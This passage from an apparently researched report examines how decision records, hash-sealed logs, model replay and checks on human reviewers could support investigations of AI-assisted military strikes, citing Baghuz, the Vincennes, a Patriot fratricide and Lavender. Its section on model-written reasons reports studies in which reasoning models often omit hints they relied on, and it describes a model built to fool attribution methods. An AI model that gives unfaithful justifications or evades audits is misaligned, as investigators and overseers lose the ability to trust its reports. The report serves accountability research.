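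No force could copy all of Maven's data sources for each target. A workable compromise is to copy whatever appeared on the screen or was used to calculate the score, and to store only identifiers for the other material available on that target. The source archives would then have to keep their old versions so that an investigator could see what a careful reviewer would have found.

### Making changes detectable

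A detailed record is of little use if the people under investigation can rewrite it. The simplest protection is an append-only log, which lets users add entries but not change or delete them. An officer who discovers a mistake adds a correction, and the original stays in place. However, an administrator with enough access can still bypass the software and edit the stored files.

Hashes make edits to recorded files detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code, or to work backwards from the code to the file.

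In a hash chain, the system calculates the code for each record from both the record and the code before it. For the 412th record of the day:

hash 412 = H(record 412, hash 411)

If an administrator later changes record 412, its hash no longer matches the one in the log. Replacing that hash creates a mismatch at record 413, since hash 413 depends on the old hash 412. To hide the edit in a log of 1,000 records, the administrator would have to recalculate hash 412 and the 588 hashes after it. A computer can do that in minutes, so a chain kept entirely inside one organisation offers limited protection against that organisation.

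The solution is to send the last code of each day to an outside body. An administrator can still rewrite the log, but the rewritten chain will end in a code that does not match the outside body's copy. The outside body needs only 64 characters a day and learns nothing about the targets.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify by inspection, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software, and a government could load new software as soon as inspectors left. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann therefore suggested checking after an attack whether a person had controlled it.

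Under their proposal, the control station records the video and other data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes might be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The government keeps this record. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits. If someone later questions an attack, the organisation can ask for the original record and check whether it produces the same hash.

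A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's data. Right after the attack, the control station sends its hash to the weapon's box. If the command came before the firing and the weapon holds the station's hash, the station and weapon were in contact at the time and the command could have caused the attack. A force faking human control would have to make both sets of records agree.

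*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) later worked out more of the procedure. It suggests that the treaty organisation wait until a record has lost its military value, perhaps for months but probably not much longer than a year. The organisation could choose attacks to check at random or because of specific suspicions, such as reactions too fast for a person or more groups of drones than the available operators could control. Altmann argues that the added cost would be negligible because armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks already. But nobody has built and tested the full scheme, and he acknowledges that researchers still need to study how governments might cheat.

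The proposal was designed to show that a person gave the command, but a reviewer of an AI-assisted strike wants to know much more. A video of an officer's hands pressing "approve" would meet its requirements even if the officer had read nothing. The sealing method works for any file, so a force could apply it to all ten fields. This would not need a treaty, since Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a voluntary measure.

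No hash can show that a record was true when the system sealed it. If an officer types a false reason for a strike, the hash will protect that false reason. A reviewer can detect the falsehood only by comparing the entry with records that the officer did not control.

### The disputed records of Baghuz

An American airstrike in Syria shows how much can depend on such comparisons. On 18 March 2019, a US jet dropped one 500-pound and two 2,000-pound bombs near the town of Baghuz, where the last fighters of Islamic State were surrounded along with many women and children. The Irish Times' *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that a secretive special operations unit called in the strike and logged it as self-defence. More than two years later, US Central Command acknowledged that 80 people had died. It counted 16 as fighters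 and four as civilians, and said the status of the other 60 was unclear.

The written log was soon disputed. Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the operations centre in Qatar, ordered the units to preserve the video and other evidence. He later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a unit had deliberately made false entries in the strike log. According to The Irish Times, he had also warned his superiors that the unit appeared to be adding details that would justify a claim of self-defence.

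Other records were also inconsistent or missing. A member of the unit told reporters that the officer who ordered the strike relied on a drone with a standard-definition camera and saw no civilians. A second drone was sending high-definition video of the same ground to Qatar, and people who watched it said it showed two or three armed men near a crowd. Analysts' chat messages noted women, children and a man with a gun, but no fighting. CENTCOM said the unit did not know the second drone was there. Gene Tate, who worked on the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, could not find the footage from the unit's own drone. He also received two copies of the casualty report. In one, a lawyer and an operations officer wrote that a violation of the law may have occurred, but the copy from CENTCOM lacked that opinion.

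The Army reached a different conclusion from Korsak. General Michael Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. US Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) found no violation of the law of war and concluded that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that the area was free of civilians. Through no fault of his own, he had relied on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett found that units had submitted reports late and had not completed the steps that would have brought the case to Congress. He found no evidence that anyone did this to conceal the strike, and he agreed with the inspector general's office that the complaint to its hotline was unsubstantiated. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary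 action*, nobody was disciplined.

Garrett had access to classified evidence that the reporters did not have in full, so his findings deserve weight. But the public summary does not discuss the strike log specifically, and the Pentagon kept the full review secret. CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in conflict, objected that outsiders could not tell how the investigators reached their conclusions or what standard they used to separate civilians from fighters.

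Better records would have narrowed the dispute. An append-only log with hashes held elsewhere would show whether someone added the self-defence details after the strike, and when. A version history would show who removed the legal opinion from the casualty report. Neither could establish whether the original claim of self-defence was honest. An investigator would need the footage the ground commander saw, with timestamps matching those on the high-definition video and the chat messages, to determine that. Garrett's main legal finding depends on what the commander knew, so the missing footage from the unit's own drone would probably have been the most useful evidence.

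### The stock market's audit trail

At Baghuz the central problem was a few missing and disputed records. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when major share indices fell by about 5 percent in five minutes and then recovered, US stock market regulators had billions of records but could not combine them.

To learn whether buyers had disappeared before or after prices collapsed, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had to rebuild the lists of outstanding orders for thousands of shares. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that this took nearly five months and more than 5.3 billion records, and still covered only an estimated 90 percent of the day's activity. Two of the main obstacles were that staff could not identify duplicate orders and could not put events from different systems in the right sequence.

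In 2012 the SEC ordered the securities exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build a single audit trail and make brokers report to it. The trail had to follow each order from its origin to its execution or cancellation, with synchronised clocks and a code for each customer. The SEC first wanted every order to carry one identifier throughout, but after comments from the industry it accepted a system that could link different identifiers afterwards. Targeting software also needs to link identifiers, because a single target may have one number in an intelligence database, another in the nomination software and a third in the aircraft's mission file. An investigator has no record of the decision without a way to connect them.

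The consolidated audit trail took much longer and cost much more than the SEC expected. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* reports that it became fully operational only in July 2024. It handled 154 trillion events that year, more than ten times the volume in the original plan. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is still about $156 million. The SEC is now reviewing the whole system.

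Those costs are a poor guide to what a targeting record would cost, because even a very intense air campaign produces thousands of decisions a day rather than hundreds of billions of events. A more important difference is that the SEC is separate from the firms it regulates and can order them to hand over data, while a military usually designs and stores its own records and decides who may read them.

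In response to privacy concerns, the SEC no longer requires the market system to hold customers' names and addresses. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code and ask the broker for the person's identity when they need it. A targeting record could protect officers' identities in the same way, with a code for each approver and a separate list of names that only an authorised investigator could open.

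### Lost weapons, jammed links and secrecy

Many of the weapons for which records matter most, such as small attack drones, destroy themselves and their logs when they hit a target. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, where a glass box would seal it. This requires a working link, and enemy jamming is one of the main reasons to let a drone choose targets by itself. The record is therefore most likely to be incomplete when no person saw the target.

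A force can prepare for losing contact with a weapon by sealing more information before launch, including the software version, the permitted target types, the boundaries of the area and the intelligence on civilians there. The weapon can also transmit at short intervals while it still has contact. An investigator would then know what the officer authorised and where the weapon was when the link failed, but not what its camera captured in the last seconds. A missing final message would prove little by itself, because jamming and an operator switching off the transmitter would leave the same gap in the record.

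Secrecy is a weaker reason for failing to keep records, because a force can store a complete file at the highest classification and release only a hash. Secrecy causes difficulty later, when an investigator needs material from several secret programmes but has clearance for only some. At Baghuz, it separated the people who had the better video from the people who ordered the strike, and the inspector general's team later complained that CENTCOM was slow to hand over evidence. A force can reduce this problem by deciding, before anyone has a particular strike to defend, who may open a complete record.

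### Contractors and purchasing rules

Private companies build much of the software and may hold some of the data that an investigator needs. If a company hosts a model and updates it every few weeks, the military may have no copy of the version that nominated a particular target. As Ojewale and colleagues point out, no single organisation controls the whole life of a large language model, so each one has to preserve its part of the audit trail in a form that the others can link to. The military should get companies to agree to this before it signs the contract.

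According to Lugo and Davis (2026) in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, US purchasing policy only partly covers the problem. They imagined a programme to buy software that combines optical images, radar and reports of intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They then checked what the Pentagon's rules and guidance for buying software would require the programme's staff to plan for, and did the same for ordinary flight-planning software as a comparison. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

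Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on testing as explicit, but they rated the guidance on cybersecurity and traceability, which they assessed together, as only partial. They found strong security rules but no clear requirement to link each software release to the data, training settings, model and other components that went into it. Without those links, staff might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software attack, corrupted training data or a compromised model. The flight planner did not have this problem because it does not learn from data, so the usual methods of tracking software versions were enough.

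Data rights also earned a partial rating. The rules call for programmes to plan early for the rights they will need to use and maintain a system, but set no minimum requirements for recording where training data came from, how good its labels are or which version of the data a model used. The military could therefore hold a licence to the data and still lack the information needed to investigate a mistake.

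Lugo and Davis studied written policy and an imaginary programme, so their results cannot show what records any real targeting system keeps. One of them assigned all the ratings, and another expert might have rated some items differently. Even an explicit rating would have covered only part of the decision record. Tracing a software release to its training data helps explain why a model made an error, but it does not show which warning an officer dismissed or how long the officer looked at the image. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems that serve only military purposes. In the United States, some pending bills contain record-keeping clauses.

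### Logs that nobody reads

Staff time to review the records may be the hardest resource to find. If each of 1,000 daily records includes ten minutes of screen recording, one day produces about 167 hours of video, which would take about 21 eight-hour shifts to watch. Few commands would assign that many people to watch recordings of strikes that appeared to go well.

Unread logs also tend to deteriorate, because nobody notices when a field stays empty or a clock drifts. Brokers' reports to an earlier market system went through more than 40 billion automatic checks a day, and the SEC found that these rejected almost 425,000 reports a day for correction. When one firm reported sending an order that another had no record of receiving, neither firm corrected the mismatch, and it stayed in the data permanently. A targeting system could run similar checks every night to flag a strike without a matching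 approval, an approval without a stored image, or a bomb missing from an aircraft with no logged strike. These checks would reveal a broken record while the people involved still remembered what had happened, though they would not show whether an attack was lawful.

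## Reconstructing what the software did

An investigator needs to know what the software displayed and why. The output stored in the decision record usually shows what it displayed, but the reason is harder to find because a model that has learned from data has no written rule to look up. Two accidents with older air-defence systems show how much investigators can learn from recorded data and written rules before they have to experiment on the software itself.

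### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared their accounts with magnetic tapes from the ship's computers, which a courier had carried to a naval laboratory in Virginia.

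The tapes showed the aircraft climbing throughout its flight and sending only a civilian identification code. It was at 12,950 feet and still climbing when the ship fired its first missile, but several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet and descending. Readings from a nearby frigate, the Sides, matched the tapes. A separate identification display had briefly shown a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the main system never attached that code to the airliner.

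The tapes also contain a possible clue to the crew's mistake. During the approach, the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131. Two minutes before the missiles launched, an operator called up 4474, which by then belonged to a different aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380. The ship later reported a speed of 445 knots for its supposed fighter. Later analysts have suspected that the crew confused the two aircraft, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports of descent with the data.

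The recorded data showed that the machine was not at fault, but they did not explain the decision to fire. Analysts could reconstruct which buttons many console operators had pressed and what was on their readouts. They could not do this for the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, because nobody could extract data from the display system those three used. The record was therefore missing this information for the person who turned the firing key. Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the decision, but General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

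### The Patriot's written criteria

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF board of inquiry, traces the error to the criteria in the Patriot's computer. They covered flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification signal, and were broad enough to fit anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent to base. Because people had written these criteria down, the board could compare them with the Tornado's flight to explain the classification. It could also conclude that an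 encrypted reply from the aircraft would have prevented the classification, and that if the battery had held its fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The summary mentions no recordings from the Patriot. The board also could not establish directly why the aircraft had not replied. Ground crew had found the transponder working before engine start, and the navigator had checked its switches, but the board had no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The board inferred a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

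The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts gives two reasons why the investigation took 12 months. The inquiry was waiting for a study of the transponder, and it had difficulty getting American technical data in a format compatible with British systems. A decision record that only the manufacturer's software can open would cause the same compatibility problem.

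### Replaying the warehouse nomination

With a learned model, investigators have no list of criteria to compare with the target. According to Just Security, users can see such a system's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. Replay uses those inputs and outputs.

In the invented warehouse case, the software gave the building a score of 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. The investigator checks the hashes of the stored inputs, loads the recorded software version and settings, and runs the nomination again. If the score is 0.87 again, the record probably contains everything that affected it. Any other score means something is missing or has changed, and the investigator should find out what before testing further.

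The investigator should then run the same inputs through other versions of the software. If the previous version scores the warehouse at 0.62, the update probably put the building on the list, and the investigator should ask who approved the update and what its tests found. If a later version scores it at 0.55, that suggests developers have since changed something relevant. It does not suggest that anyone knew of a problem on the day of the strike, which is the date that matters for judging the commander.

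A counterfactual test keeps the version fixed and changes one input. The results for the warehouse might look like this:

| Change to the stored inputs | Score | Above 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | Yes |
| Delete the nine-year-old "military storage" entry | 0.41 | No |
| Delete the radio signal | 0.78 | No |
| Delete the satellite image of the trucks | 0.83 | Yes |
| Keep the old entry but date it last month | 0.87 | Yes |

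The fall to 0.41 shows that this version, given the other evidence, would not have nominated the warehouse without the old label. The test does not show that the label was wrong, because a real military store with an old label could produce the same numbers. Proof that the building belonged to a food distributor has to come from another source. Even without the label, the warehouse might still have been attacked, since an analyst might have nominated it by hand.

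In the last row, changing the date made no difference, so the software apparently gave no weight to the entry's age. This result may matter more for the future than the others, because the same flaw could affect every target with an old file. The flaw needs a policy-level review as well as an answer about this strike.

Deleting an input can mislead, because the model's training data may not have included files without a database entry, and the model may respond oddly to one. The investigator should also try realistic replacements, such as "commercial storage" or "use unknown". If they all bring the score well below 0.80, the finding is more secure. If two databases held copies of the same analyst's note, deleting either copy alone might leave the score at 0.87 and make both look irrelevant, so the investigator would have to remove them together.

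Without the radio signal, the score is 0.78, just under the threshold. Whether the signal was decisive depends on how much the score varies when the inputs stay the same.

### Missing inputs, new models and chained systems

A replay can fail because the record lacks an input that nobody recognized as one. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found an example while testing whether language models give the same answers on different processors. The template that wraps each request to the model Llama 3.2 normally inserts a date. When a test ran past midnight, the model received different text, and up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave diverging answers that looked like an effect of the hardware. An investigator who replayed a March nomination in September could likewise blame the hardware for a difference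 caused by the date. The record should therefore hold the full text that reached the model, including anything the software added.

The model may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may replace a model without notice and keep the same name. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that providers also retire old versions on a few months' notice. A year after a strike, investigators might have nothing to replay unless the military has archived the model, the software that ran it and the hardware drivers. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's core software-buying guidance gives weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance, so some programmes may not have planned to keep old versions.

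In many systems, one program's output becomes the next program's input. Suzuki, who works for a Japanese software company, built such a system to check whether documents about medical devices met regulatory requirements. It read the documents, retrieved the six most relevant passages and asked a language model for a judgement. Suzuki then ran the whole system on a different model of graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. The system extracted different text from 10 of the 43 documents with scanned pages. The retrieved passages and prompts changed in 126 of 776 assessments, and the final label changed in 34.

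Suzuki could locate each difference because the system stored a hash after every stage. A targeting chain needs the same stage-by-stage record. If one program translates an intercepted message, another links it to a building and a third scores the building, an investigator with only the final score cannot tell which program introduced an error.

### Why language models give different answers

A language model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Suzuki sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two access routes) five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their label for at least one request. In five identical runs asking whether a study met a numerical minimum, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

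The cited evidence varied more than the verdicts. On the first day, the same model changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests but cited different passages on 23. Suzuki measured consistency, not accuracy, and the documents concerned blood glucose meters. However, asking a model whether a target file meets a verification requirement is a similar task, so a replay could return the original verdict with different evidence.

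Some variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and normally picks among them partly at random. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. Most of the deployments in Suzuki's test rejected or ignored that setting. One model that accepted it, Claude Haiku 4.5, still changed its label on four requests through Anthropic's service but on none through Amazon's, a difference that a record giving only the model's name would not show.

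The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why the order changes. A server handles requests in batches, and batch size affects how the processor groups its additions, so the number of other people using the server can change an answer. The company asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Because each token depends on those before it, a tiny difference that decides between two nearly tied options can alter everything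 that follows. On a day of 1,000 strikes, a model's answer about one building might depend on how many other analysts were using the system.

Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. On a mathematics test, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, removed nearly all the variation. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the software that runs the model as another source of variation.

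### Making a replay exact

The main remedy is to fix the order of the additions whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a speed test that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that the remedy can slow responses for everyone who shares a server. When one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole group's output fell by more than half. The paper's system lets the model write at full speed. Then, only for requests that need repeatable answers, it rechecks the text under fixed conditions and rewrites any part that differs. A force could apply these checks to target nominations and not to routine queries.

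A setting labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee that software will repeat its calculations exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used programs for running language models. Three of the four configurations gave exactly repeatable calculations with a Llama model, but all four failed some tests with a Gemma model. The mismatches were in the numbers used to choose each token, and would not always change the text. Qin and colleagues also built their own program and used mathematical proofs to check its design. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

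A further obstacle is that a force may have replaced its processors before an inquiry begins. Cooper and colleagues got identical results from three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the part of the model that does most of the arithmetic. Suzuki's chain, run with fixed settings on one GPU model, reproduced all 776 assessments exactly, even after interruptions and on another machine. The language-model stage ran about 18 percent slower in a test with several requests at once.

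A military that runs its own models can therefore replay a decision exactly if it prepares before the strike. Suzuki's results suggest that it often cannot do so with a commercial service, although a classified installation may behave differently from the public ones tested.

If exact replay is impossible, the investigator can repeat the test many times and compare the ranges of scores. Suppose 200 runs of the unchanged warehouse file score between 0.84 and 0.90. Runs without the old label score between 0.38 and 0.45, so the label's effect is far larger than the random variation. Runs without the radio signal score between 0.75 and 0.81, some above the threshold and some below it, so the investigator cannot say that the signal was decisive. The stored output remains the best evidence of what the reviewer saw.

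### Dividing a score among the inputs

Some software comes with an explanation that assigns each input a share of the score. These explanations, called feature attributions, often use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the score.

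For the warehouse, this requires four more invented scores: 0.10 with no inputs, 0.70 with the label alone, 0.30 with the radio signal alone and 0.20 with the image alone. There are six possible orders. The label comes first in two, last in two, and second in one order after each of the other inputs, so its share is:

⅓(0.70 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.78 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.83 − 0.30) + ⅓(0.87 − 0.41) ≈ 0.54

The radio signal gets 0.15 and the image 0.08. The three shares add up to 0.77, the difference between the full score and the score with no inputs. The ranking is useful, but a reader who saw only the radio signal's 0.15 might not realise that removing the signal brings the score close to the threshold.

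The shares become less reliable with real data. An image has too many pixels for software to try every order, so it estimates the shares from a sample of altered inputs. Other methods draw a heat map over the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these by scrambling what a model had learned. Some methods drew nearly the same map afterwards, so their maps reflected the outlines in the picture more than how the model reached its result. Two years later, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the altered inputs that two popular attribution methods generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. An attribution can suggest which input to test, but the investigator still has to change that input and run the model again.

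### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can also write its reasons in ordinary prose. The warehouse file might include the sentence "Six trucks at the loading dock and recent military radio traffic indicate an active supply site." This sentence is plausible and describes the evidence accurately, but it leaves out the old label.

Researchers test such reasons by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mention a hint they relied on less than 20 percent of the time. The experiment behind that figure, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, found higher averages.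 Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, though many individual results were below 20 percent.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers ask a model for an answer without any reasoning, or replace its reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning the model wrote may not have been necessary.

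Some evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models did substantially better than models without that training, though the test used only one type of hint. Most of these experiments used quiz questions and models that have since been replaced, so the percentages should not be applied directly to targeting software.

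An investigator can test a particular justification without relying on averages. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors cited as decisive in a model's justification and checks whether the answer changes as the justification implies. In the warehouse case, the software still nominates the building when the investigator deletes the trucks, but stops when the investigator deletes the label, which the justification never mentioned. The justification therefore explains the nomination poorly, even though every fact in it is true.

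If one model scores targets and a separate language model writes the files, the language model has no access to the calculation behind the score. It receives only the evidence and the score, and writes a justification for the score. Asking it after a strike why the target received that score would only produce another justification of the same kind.

A generated justification is therefore evidence of what the approver was given to read, but not, by itself, of why the software proposed a target. An investigator judging the approver's decision needs the exact wording, because someone who saw a confident sentence about trucks and radio traffic, and nothing about a nine-year-old label, had less reason to open the database entry.

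## Checking what the human reviewer did

Once investigators know what the software displayed, they can examine how the reviewer used it. The log records the same approval whether the reviewer judged carefully or clicked by reflex. Other evidence in the decision record can help investigators tell the two apart, though most of it shows the reviewer's actions rather than their reasoning.

### Signs of a real review

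Review time is the easiest sign of a reviewer's attention to measure. Suppose a target file contains 400 words and three images. At 240 words a minute, the text alone takes 100 seconds to read, so an officer who approved the target in 20 seconds did not read all of it in that sitting. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the officer read the file, because the officer may have left it open during a phone call. A quick approval may also be justified if the officer studied the building the day before, or if live video shows a launcher firing. If a command responds by setting a minimum review time, some reviewers will wait for the approval button to unlock without reading the file.

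The list of pages a reviewer opened is more informative, provided the investigator checks which pages they were. In the invented warehouse case, the reviewer spent 50 seconds on the satellite image but never opened the nine-year-old entry that the nomination depended on. Even a page the reviewer opened may not have influenced the decision. The Australian Army Research Centre's simulations of decisions about lethal force suggest that people do not always take an AI tool's data into account.

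A reviewer can also consult sources that the software did not use, such as new drone footage. The investigator should count original sources rather than documents, because three reports based on one intercepted call are one piece of evidence. Consulting other sources takes time, and *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the US think tank IAPS, warns that recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure.

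A low rejection rate may reflect good nominations or careless review. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 990 are correct. A careful reviewer catches eight of the ten errors and mistakenly rejects ten good targets, for a rejection rate of 1.8 percent. A careless reviewer who rejects 18 nominations at random has the same rate but will usually catch none of the errors. A high rate may also have different causes, such as poor software or an overcautious reviewer.

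Warnings were reportedly dismissed before the Minab strike. A dismissed warning is stronger evidence against the reviewer if such warnings were usually right. If the same alert about old data appears on 600 of 1,000 nominations and rarely matters, reviewers will learn to dismiss it, and much of the fault lies with whoever designed it. The investigator should therefore find out how often that alert had been correct and whether the reviewer checked anything after dismissing it.

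Planted false targets avoid some of these ambiguities because the examiner knows the right answer. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and afterward tells the screener which were tests. A targeting command could insert invented nominations with realistic flaws, such as an outdated label, and count how many each reviewer rejects. It would also need to plant sound nominations, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The software must block every planted target from reaching an aircraft, even if all the reviewers approve it.

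A small test can make a reviewer seem more reliable than they are. A reviewer who catches five out of five planted targets might still have a true detection rate as low as 55 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Catching 20 out of 20 raises that lower limit to 86 percent. How often planted targets appear in the queue also affects the result. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images of simulated luggage missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A test with many planted targets would therefore overstate how well reviewers find rare errors in real work. No armed force appears to have published results from such tests on live targeting.

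Good test results show how a reviewer usually works. But an officer who catches 95 percent of the targets planted to test reviewers may still have skipped the file under investigation, so the investigator also has to look at the record of that decision.

### The reporting on Lavender

The most detailed public allegations that human review was nominal concern Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that had learned from data on known militants and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

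According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then authorised sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Officers had to treat its selections of suspected junior militants essentially as orders and no longer had to examine the intelligence behind them. They still checked that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, processed dozens a day and said, "I had zero added value as a human." An examination of expected civilian harm followed, but the officers said in the first weeks the army applied a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target.

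Even if the sample check was sound, it was a policy-level review. If the sample contained 300 people, random error alone would put the true accuracy anywhere between about 87 and 93 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, a list of 37,000 people, the peak the officers reported, would include about 3,700 unidentified mistakes. According to B., most errors involved a phone that a Hamas member had given to a son, a brother or another man, so checking that the target was male would catch few of them. The accuracy figure also applied only to the score threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and that when it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to select police and civil defence workers. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact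 approximations.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In a longer description of its procedures, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says an analyst must identify each target after an independent examination, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Under these procedures, an operational commander then decides whether to strike, and the expected military advantage and civilian harm must be assessed for that particular attack.

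The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation, which supports parts of both accounts. It reports that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. It also reports that the army relaxed its rules for confirming Lavender's predictions, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the predictions at all. Soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the database. A match could show that the right man was at home, but some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether he was still an active member.

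Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's investigation when they suggest that the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. The article supports this only in part, because it also describes periods when staff had to confirm only that the target was male. The evidence for each claim differs considerably:

| Claim | Who supports it | What the IDF has stated |
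|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists and analysts use it | The IDF | It is a database, and never the sole basis for a target |
| A tool ranks people by their likeness to known militants | Footage and slides from an Israeli commander's 2023 lecture, and anonymous sources | It does not use AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's anonymous officers | It is not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack |
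| A sample showed 90% accuracy, and the army then authorised sweeping use | Abraham's anonymous officers | Its rules require a person to identify every target |
| Checks took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, B. | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Staff at times checked only that the target was male | Abraham's officers and one of the Post's anonymous sources | An authorised officer must also approve each target |
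| The army cut the human-derived intelligence needed from two pieces to one | Two of the Post's anonymous sources | Its published account gives no required number |

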